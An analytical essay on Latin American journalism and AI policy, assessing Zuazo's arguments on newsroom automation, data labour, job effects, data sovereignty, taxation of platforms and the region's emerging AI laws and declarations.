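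Zuazo takes her figures on adoption from other surveys. In 2023 the Inter-American Press Association asked 320 media outlets about AI. About 73% wanted to understand its advantages better, 21% were exploring it, and only five outlets said they were at the forefront.

Individual journalists soon adopted generative AI faster than their employers did. For *Usos del ChatGPT en la prensa escrita de Argentina* (2024), Ibarreche, De Toma and colleagues surveyed 107 Argentine print and online journalists in September and October 2024. They found that 82% had used ChatGPT for work, to generate ideas, look for information and draft text, while their newsrooms had almost no rules about it. The researchers do not claim that their sample is representative. The survey circulated through university and union networks, and 88% of the answers came from the city and province of Buenos Aires.

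### Three uses of automation

Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking organisation, built Chequeabot to search news sites, social networks and political speeches for checkable statements. A journalist then chooses which ones to check and decides whether they are true. Chequeado used it for half of its fact-checks in 2020, and by 2023 organisations in seven Latin American countries were using it. Its adoption by other fact-checkers is good evidence that it is useful. A journalist wastes only a few seconds if Chequeabot picks out a sentence that contains no factual claim, although nobody may notice a false statement that it misses.

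In 2019 the Peruvian outlet Ojo Público launched FUNES, which scores more than 245,000 public contracts for corruption risk using 20 indicators. Ernesto Cabral, one of its journalists, said that exposing a single contract usually leads to the removal of one official but leaves the corrupt system in place, so the team looked for patterns across all the contracts. FUNES won a Sigma data journalism award in 2020. Ojo Público later built Quispe Chequea, which helps produce audio fact-checks in Quechua, Aymara and Awajún.

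FUNES and the program in Salta both assign risk scores, yet Zuazo praises one and condemns the other. I think there is a good reason for this — 

the people whom FUNES scores are officials and suppliers spending public money, and a reporter has to confirm a suspicion before publishing it. A high score proves nothing by itself. A remote district may attract only one bidder for an honest contract.

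Synthetic presenters are harder to defend. In March 2023 the Mexican broadcaster Grupo Fórmula introduced NAT, a computer-generated woman who reads 90-second blocks of news. The team built her in three weeks because they wanted to be first in Latin America. They invented a face and used an existing synthetic voice because copying a real person raised unsettled legal questions. They also had trouble getting the image generator to produce the Mexican appearance they wanted, because its training images included too few people who looked like that. Grupo Fórmula soon added a male presenter, MAX, for sport and finance.

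Oswaldo Aguilar, a manager at the company, told Zuazo that NAT takes more work than a traditional segment and creates jobs. She reports this without asking a presenter or a union, though she herself advises looking beyond the provider. Extra work in the first months is also weak evidence of how many staff will be needed once production becomes routine. Venezuelan journalists later used the technology for a stronger reason, to avoid showing their faces during the arrests that followed the disputed presidential election of July 2024. A group of news outlets had two AI presenters, El Pana and La Chama, read the news for them.

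### Review and disclosure

In older newsroom automation, journalists wrote a template for a football result or an election count, and a program inserted the latest figures. An editor who trusted the template and the data could trust the article. A generative model also writes the sentences, and it can produce fluent but false statements. Zuazo therefore advised journalists in 2023 not to use these tools where precision matters or as their only source, and to have people review the output before publication.

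Derechos Digitales (2025) made the same point on 16 May 2025, warning that these errors are inventions presented as fact and are most dangerous in newsrooms without human review. Two days later, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list in which ten of the fifteen books did not exist, including a novel attributed to the Chilean writer Isabel Allende. A freelancer had used AI to compile the list, and neither he nor the company that supplied the supplement had checked it. Any editor with time for a quick search could have found the mistake. The Mexican journalist Mauricio Cabrera told readers of his newsletter that media companies have so far cared more about making more content than better content, and a newsroom with that aim will be tempted to cut the review.

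Zuazo also wants newsrooms to tell readers when an article was made with the help of AI. She considers this information as relevant as the sources or the author's name. Readers have few other ways to find out. She warned that programs for detecting AI text had a wide margin of error, and OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 because it was too inaccurate.

However, newsrooms that disclose their use of AI can lose trust to those that use it without saying so. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that the label made people rate headlines as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Readers assumed that AI had done everything. Specifying what AI did, such as transcribing the interview for an article a reporter wrote, should reduce this misunderstanding.

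### Copyright, sources and local tools

Journalists' work is also used to train these models. In a webinar cited by Zuazo, Jenna Burrell, research director at Data & Society, said that the models are based on reporters' copyrighted work but that reporters receive no compensation. Some publishers have since made deals or gone to court. The Associated Press agreed in July 2023 to share news content with OpenAI, while the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December and, as Ibarreche and colleagues recount, demanded billions of dollars. A small Bolivian outlet has no archive that OpenAI needs to license and cannot afford such a lawsuit.

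Zuazo cites a *Washington Post* investigation to show that ChatGPT's news sources come mostly from the United States and Britain. The *Post* analysed C4, a public collection of web pages that Google had used to train some of its models, because OpenAI does not disclose its training data. The imbalance probably exists in both datasets, but the investigation did not measure it in ChatGPT's.

To protect sources, Zuazo advises journalists to start by reading a tool's terms on data use and storage. Gia Castello, an activist she quotes, recommends using a separate email address and a VPN, which hides the user's location. These measures help disguise the reporter but don't protect a source named in notes pasted into the tool. Running an open model on the newsroom's own computer is safer for sensitive material because the notes stay on that computer. This advice matters more when journalists use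 ChatGPT without any newsroom policy, as most of the Argentine respondents did.

Zuazo favours local tools partly because they give a newsroom more control and partly because foreign ones can fail on local material. When the Argentine project Visión Latina tried existing face recognition software on a television archive, it misidentified President Alberto Fernández as the French singer Patrick Hernández. The team retrained the software on photographs from the newspaper *Página 12*.

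Local tools still depend on the companies that Zuazo criticises. Visión Latina came out of a Google innovation programme, Meta helped finance Smart Story, and Image2Text, a related project from Argentina, Paraguay and the Philippines, runs on Amazon's servers. A newsroom can own its data and trained model and still have to rent the rest. Good data can be harder to get than these services, and DW Akademie's *AI and journalism in Latin America* describes access to reliable information as a significant hurdle in the region. Muy Waso, a small Bolivian outlet, spent months in 2020 copying COVID-19 figures by hand from photographs and PDFs covering almost 200 municipalities before it could automate anything.

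### The people who label the data

Zuazo's concern about labour changed between 2018 and 2023. In *Los dueños de internet* she wrote that technology was destroying jobs while wages fell and households sank into debt. She contrasted the basic income that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg were proposing to soften the effects of robots with the advice people in the South received to found a start-up. Her sentence about jobs has the same fault as the headlines she criticised five years later, because it presents technology as the cause and doesn't mention employers.

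By 2023 Zuazo was asking who does the work behind AI. She cites Billy Perrigo's January 2023 report in *Time* about Kenyans who labelled offensive text for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour. They read passages describing violence and sexual abuse and marked what each contained. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter that recognises such text. Perrigo reported that OpenAI paid the contractor, Sama, $12.50 an hour. Zuazo describes the arrangement in the present tense, but Sama had ended it in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

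Similar work takes place in Latin America. For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada studied three labelling platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina, using 55 interviews and 210 sets of instructions. They found that the instructions imposed the clients' view of the world, and that workers who badly needed the income had little room to object. Zuazo's paper describes a project that organised the task differently. Journalists from Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and Colombia built a detector of misogynistic attacks on women in politics. They collected and classified the insults themselves, so people who knew the local language decided what counted as an attack.

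### Is AI taking jobs?

The Argentine journalists whom Ibarreche and colleagues surveyed in 2024 did not see ChatGPT as an immediate threat to their trade. Many held several jobs at once, so they might spend any time the tool saves on their other work. An employer could also use that time to cut staff, publish more or shorten the working day, and the technology does not determine which. Newsroom jobs also disappear for political reasons. In 2024, President Javier Milei's government shut down Argentina's state news agency, Télam, which had about 700 employees.

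AI can also hurt newsrooms without doing journalists' work. Search engines that answer a question directly give people less reason to visit the site that reported the answer, so publishers can lose the income that pays reporters. When the American site *Business Insider* dismissed 21% of its staff in May 2025, its chief executive blamed steep falls in traffic outside the company's control and announced greater use of AI in the same memo.

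Evidence from the wider economy gives young workers some reason to worry, but it does not support claims of mass unemployment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. The 19% is a gap between groups, not the share of jobs that AI eliminated, and other changes may have affected the exposed occupations at the same time.

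The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. If AI is the cause, employers there are mostly keeping existing staff and hiring fewer beginners. Surveys of working journalists would miss such a change because they leave out people who failed to get a first newsroom job. Only nine of the 107 respondents to the Argentine survey were under 26.

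## What Latin American states should do about AI

Employers decide how to use the time AI saves, but governments write the rules employers follow, and can also buy, fund or build technology themselves. In the opening chapter of her 2018 book, Zuazo asks whether there is any alternative to entrusting our lives to a handful of technology companies or falling into underdevelopment. She thinks there is, and that it has to be found through politics.

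Zuazo observes in *De la utopía al monopolio* that in the countries with the best quality of life, the state acts as a referee and makes investment in science and technology a priority. She says these countries also have egalitarian schools and a scientific system that serves national needs. She doesn't list the countries, and the causation may be reversed, since rich countries can afford better laboratories and regulators.

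Zuazo relies mainly on Mariana Mazzucato, who uses the iPhone's public origins to argue that the state can create markets because it will take risks that investors avoid. Many economists would limit the state to correcting market failures, such as the lack of private money for basic research. Alberto Mingardi objected in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State* (2015) that the American officials who paid for early computer networks had no plan for a consumer industry. If he is right, the history supports funding research more than it supports choosing which industries to build.

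Zuazo complained to Tripodi in 2018 that the Argentine state did neither job properly. It mentored start-ups, picking a few promising ideas and giving them some help, but then had no say if the company succeeded or dismissed its staff. She wanted the state to favour free or replicable hardware and software, so that others could reuse an invention. Mazzucato would also give the public a share of the profits. The two aims conflict to some extent, because a company earns less from something that rivals, including Google, can copy.

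By 2020 Zuazo had a more practical proposal. She told Linares and colleagues that Argentina should store sensitive public data with ARSAT, the state telecommunications company. Agencies would have to know that this capacity existed, and would need staff to guide them and officials who trusted the public administration. She expected local storage to cost more at first and less in the long run, but gave no figures. It also has physical risks. *ILIA 2025* (2025), an index of AI in Latin America from CEPAL, the United Nations' economic commission for the region, presents Amazon's cloud as a success because it kept the courts of Rio Grande do Sul working after catastrophic floods. To do as well, a public system would need backups far from its main site.

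Brazil offers better support for her view that the state can build alternatives. Its central bank launched Pix, an instant payment system that is free for individuals, in November 2020, and most Brazilian adults now use it. The central bank could require large banks to join, a power few public bodies have over the companies they hope to replace.

### What Barcelona tried

The last chapter of *Los dueños de internet* is about cities that have tried to make technology serve their residents. Zuazo's main example in the 2018 interview was Barcelona, which she credited with technological sovereignty, meaning a society's ability to choose, build and control the technology it depends on. She said companies with public contracts there had to share the user data they stored so the government could decide what to do with it.

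She also said that companies could not cut off services such as telephone and wifi when users struggled to pay. La Nación describes a narrower rule about electricity. In 2017 the city council would buy power only from companies that agreed not to disconnect people who could prove they were too poor to pay. Endesa, a large supplier, refused and went to court. A group of cooperatives and small suppliers accepted the condition and won the contract. Joan Subirats, a political scientist in the city government, admitted that other public services did not yet have alternatives to the big providers.

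The city also bought software from local companies and cooperatives instead of Microsoft, laid 500 kilometres of its own optical fibre and revised its contracts with technology suppliers. Francesca Bria (2024), who ran the city's digital policy, says the aim was to manage data as a common good. Subirats said years of work had shown that this approach was more efficient than the market, but he was judging his own government.

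The best evidence of success is Decidim, an online platform where residents propose and discuss policies. According to Barcelona City Council's *Barcelona becomes the world capital of open technologies*, 450 institutions around the world now use it, and Barcelona's own site has 180,000 registered users. The code is open, so other governments could adopt it cheaply, which is what Zuazo meant by replicable technology. But participation software is much easier to replace than a search engine, and a Latin American mayor cannot call on European Union law or research money as Barcelona could.

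### Fines and taxes

A city cannot break up Google or change corporate tax. In *Google y el monopolio de los datos*, Zuazo discusses the European Commission's June 2017 decision to fine the company €2.42 billion (about $2.7 billion) for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Google had 90 days to stop or face further penalties of up to 5% of daily revenue. Zuazo puts the parent company's annual revenue at $90 billion, which makes the fine equal to about eleven days' revenue.

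Google changed how it displayed shopping results but appealed. It lost in the EU's General Court in November 2021 and in the Court of Justice in September 2024, fourteen years after the investigation began. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered it to pay two German price comparison services a total of about €570 million in damages over the same conduct, and Google said it would appeal.

This supports Zuazo's complaint that regulators can take seven years to build a case while a technology company can reinvent its business in two months. She also cites Evgeny Morozov, who argues that companies respond to stricter rules by moving into technologies the rules don't cover. But the Google case had effects beyond the fine. The EU's Digital Markets Act now bans the largest platforms from ranking their own services above those of rivals, so the Commission no longer has to prove in each case that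 the practice harms competition. Most Latin American countries would get little from a similar fine unless they could also sustain years of litigation.

Zuazo is more consistent about taxation. In 2018 she called tax avoidance the main problem with many technology companies, and in 2020 she said they should pay under the same rules as any other company. The 2020 demand may be too modest, because ordinary corporate tax applies where a company records its profit, and a platform can have millions of users in Argentina but record very little taxable profit there.

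Argentina has charged value added tax on foreign digital services since 2018, but subscribers bear much of the cost. A tax on a platform's local revenue works even if the platform reports its profits elsewhere, but companies that are losing money have to pay it too. It can also provoke retaliation. Canada abandoned its digital services tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it.

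### A national data fund

Zuazo wants regulators to concentrate on Google's data, so she imagines a prosecutor who asks the company to put its databases in citizens' hands, or persuades politicians to tax it more, instead of fining it in each country. These proposals are her own. She also quotes Morozov's detailed plan for a national data fund, but doesn't say how she would run one. She reports two market schemes as well, a single account through which each user would control the money from their data and a company that pays people for it. She doubts these would change much, because each extra piece of data is worth so little.

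Under Morozov's plan, all of a country's citizens would jointly own its data. Anyone could build a service with the data in a competitive, heavily regulated market, and would pay a share of the profits into a fund. A start-up in Córdoba could then train a search engine on the same Argentine queries that Google uses. The plan doesn't specify who would represent the owners. Individuals might want to withdraw their own records even if a majority had voted to license them.

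The profit share would probably raise less than its supporters hope. Alphabet's $90 billion of revenue, spread over the 2 billion Android devices that Zuazo mentions, comes to $45 per device. If a fifth of that were profit and the fund took a tenth of the profit, it would receive 90 cents per person. Argentina, with about 45 million people, would collect roughly $40 million a year, assuming advertisers value an Argentine user as much as an American one. Companies could also shift the profits abroad, as they do to avoid tax. The fund therefore makes more sense as a way to help rivals than to raise money.

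Sharing the data without exposing people would be difficult. In 2006 the internet company AOL published 20 million searches by about 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. A fund could more safely let developers run programs on its own computers without taking away copies of the data, but someone would have to manage those computers and check what leaves them.

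A government with access to the data fund might be more dangerous than Google. The facial recognition system in Buenos Aires is one reason for concern. Another is the AI unit that Argentina's security ministry created in July 2024, whose tasks include predicting crimes. Zuazo prefers a state to a private company when many people take part in the state's decisions, but the law would need to guarantee that participation before a data fund held any data.

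A country as small as Uruguay, with 3.5 million people, produces too few rare searches to train a strong competitor, and a global company might leave rather than hand over its records. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in 2023 to avoid paying publishers. A regional fund would be large enough to matter, but its members would first have to agree on privacy law. Developers would still need a lot of computing power, and Zuazo writes that Google's servers and chips make its machine learning almost unbeatable.

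Part of the idea has already reached the courts. In September 2025 a federal judge in Washington ordered Google to share some of its search index and data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors, and Google has appealed. The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes a similar duty. Both measures give rivals access to data without making citizens its owners, so nobody has to decide who would govern a fund.

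### Two texts from 2021 and 2023

In her 2023 paper, Zuazo says less about data ownership and more about ethics and human rights. One of the two documents she relies on is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 member states adopted by consensus in November 2021. It calls for rules that make AI beneficial and for fair access to its advances. It recommends that governments assess the effects of AI systems, keep people responsible for them and protect privacy, and that nobody use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. UNESCO also offers a method for judging whether a country is ready, which covers its laws, society, economy, science and infrastructure.

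The Recommendation is not a treaty. UNESCO can ask governments to report on their progress, but it cannot fine them or stop a company from releasing a product. The United States, home to most of the companies Zuazo worries about, was not a UNESCO member in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

Researchers wrote the Montevideo Declaration and presented it in March 2023 at Khipu, a Latin American AI meeting. Zuazo counts more than 30 specialists behind it, while Mediabanco reported more than 100 signatories. The declaration says that a technology has no social value if it simplifies tasks for a few people while putting many others at high risk. It calls for elected bodies to make the major decisions and for developers to assess risks during design. Governments would need the means to suspend a technology whose risks are unacceptable,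 which the signatories had no power to do themselves. Fundación Vía Libre (2023), an Argentine digital rights group, reported that the text also calls on companies and governments to take Latin America's particular problems into account.

Their text influenced governments. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2023) reported that 20 countries signed a declaration in Santiago in October 2023, and the *Declaración de Santiago* cites the researchers' document as a source. Ministers adopted a separate *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024) the following October. The OECD's policy database entry *Declaración de Montevideo* describes the latest step, a declaration signed in Santo Domingo in June 2026 with a roadmap for 2026 and 2027 that covers regulation, work, vulnerable groups and the environment. Each declaration has committed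 governments to more specific topics than the last, but carrying them out still depends on national law.

### From declarations to laws

Latin American countries have produced many proposals for regulating AI. Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos, a project at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, maintains a database of AI bills, decrees and other rules from across the region. Passing and applying bills has proved much harder than drafting them.

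Peru was the first of the larger countries to legislate, passing a short law to promote AI in July 2023 and issuing detailed rules in September 2025. The rules forbid some uses, place extra duties on high-risk systems and give different sectors between one and four years to comply. A digital government secretariat oversees compliance, but the rules set no fines, so punishment depends on other laws, such as those on data protection.

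Chile's government proposed a stricter law in May 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies sent it to the Senate in October 2025. Like the EU's AI Act, it sorts AI systems by risk. Under the original bill, the new data protection agency could impose fines of up to about $1.4 million. In December 2024, Brazil's Senate approved a bill with fines of up to 2% of revenue, capped at 50 million reais (about $8 million at the time). A special committee in the lower house was still working on the bill at the end of 2025. Before the Senate vote, senators removed social media recommendation systems from the list of high-risk uses. Zuazo has criticised these systems since 2018.

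In Argentina, legislators have introduced several AI bills, but President Javier Milei has tried to attract investors by promising light regulation. In October 2025 OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a data centre in Patagonia that could cost up to $25 billion. The letter does not oblige anyone to build it. The data centre would give Argentina less control than the project's size suggests, because the company that rents the machines decides what runs on them.

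### Do strict rules drive away investment?

Business groups and consultants worry that Latin America will regulate AI before it has much of an AI industry. Fernández de Córdova, Forero and colleagues (2025), in *Desafíos regulatorios de la IA en Latam*, a report for the consultancy Niubox, present AI as an economic force that will redefine the region's ability to compete. On this view, a start-up pays much the same as Google to document a high-risk system but has far fewer customers to spread the cost over, and investors can choose a country with lighter rules. Copying Europe is also risky because its rules are still changing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems.

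Studies of European data protection law give this argument some support. Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), found that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), found that websites dropped many of their smaller technology suppliers when the law took effect, which increased Google's relative share. That result should worry Zuazo more than the loss of investment, because a law she might welcome as a limit on Google could strengthen the company.

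The size of fines raises the same difficulty. A maximum of $1.4 million could ruin a Chilean start-up, but Alphabet earned that much about every eight minutes in 2016. Fines in proportion to revenue, without a low ceiling, would be fairer to small companies and deter large ones more. Duties that apply only to big developers, or to systems that decide on benefits, jobs and policing, would do the same.

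Light regulation has not attracted much investment either. According to *ILIA 2025*, the region produces 6.6% of the world's output but receives only 1.12% of AI investment. Strict AI laws cannot explain that gap, because almost none were in force. Electricity, skilled workers, market size and economic stability probably matter more at present.

Civil society groups such as Derechos Digitales object to who gets to write the rules. A company can pay lawyers to answer a technical consultation, but a food courier or an Indigenous community may not hear about it until the deadline has passed. The girls on Salta's list did not help design the program that scored them. CELE (2025), a freedom of expression centre at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, mapped AI rules partly to see whether Latin American countries were copying foreign models. Consultation could reduce the risk of copying by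 showing which local uses cause harm. But it takes time and money, and a government can hold many meetings and then ignore what people said.

Zuazo proposed co-regulation for platforms, in which the state, universities and civil society share in setting the rules that companies now set alone. She wanted each country to do this carefully under its own media law. Her proposal addresses the complaint about copying Europe better than the complaint about cost.

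### Enforcement, bargaining power and cost

How well a law works depends on the body that enforces it, as UNDP's *Los Retos de la Gobernanza Digital en América Latina y el Caribe* (2026) recognises when it turns from what to regulate to how to do it. Argentina's data protection law of 2000 capped a fine at 100,000 pesos, which was worth $100,000 when Congress passed the law and less than $100 by 2025. A competent agency can do a lot even without an AI law. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts or face a daily fine of 50,000 reais. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users and make it easier for them to object.

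Brazil can do this partly because Meta would not lightly give up a market of more than 200 million people. When the social network X defied Brazil's Supreme Court in 2024, the court blocked it for over a month until it paid its fines and appointed a legal representative. Bolivia or Paraguay could not expect a company to respond the same way, so smaller countries have more to gain from acting as a bloc. The development bank CAF called for this in 2023, but a bloc has to agree on rules and then enforce them. The EU can fine Google because its members gave the Commission that power. Latin American governments have given no regional body similar power, and their politics differ widely. Brazil is pursuing regulation, while Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promises to avoid it.

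Large countries also face pressure from Washington. In July 2025 the United States opened a trade investigation into Brazil that covered its treatment of American technology companies and its electronic payment services, including Pix. That November Argentina promised, as part of a trade framework with the United States, not to discriminate against American digital services. Such promises could limit future taxes, public purchasing and AI law, and a government negotiating alone will find them harder to refuse.

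The countries could share computers, data and engineers without a common law. In February 2026 CENIA, the Chilean AI centre whose director Zuazo quoted in 2023, launched Latam-GPT, a language model built with partners across the region. AFP reported a budget of about $550,000, which almost any government could afford. CENIA kept the cost down by starting with an open model from Meta and training it on Amazon's cloud. It can keep and adapt the model even if Meta stops publishing new ones, but it would need rented machines or a public supercomputer for another large round of training. Brazil's 2024 national AI plan is much more ambitious, at 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) over four years, and includes a supercomputer.

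A ministry can translate documents and answer routine questions with an open model running on a few servers rather than a supercomputer, and keep its records in the country. A model trained on regional data is worth the extra expense if it handles Quechua, Guaraní or Argentine administrative law better than a cheaper foreign one. The ministry can test this on its own files before it pays.
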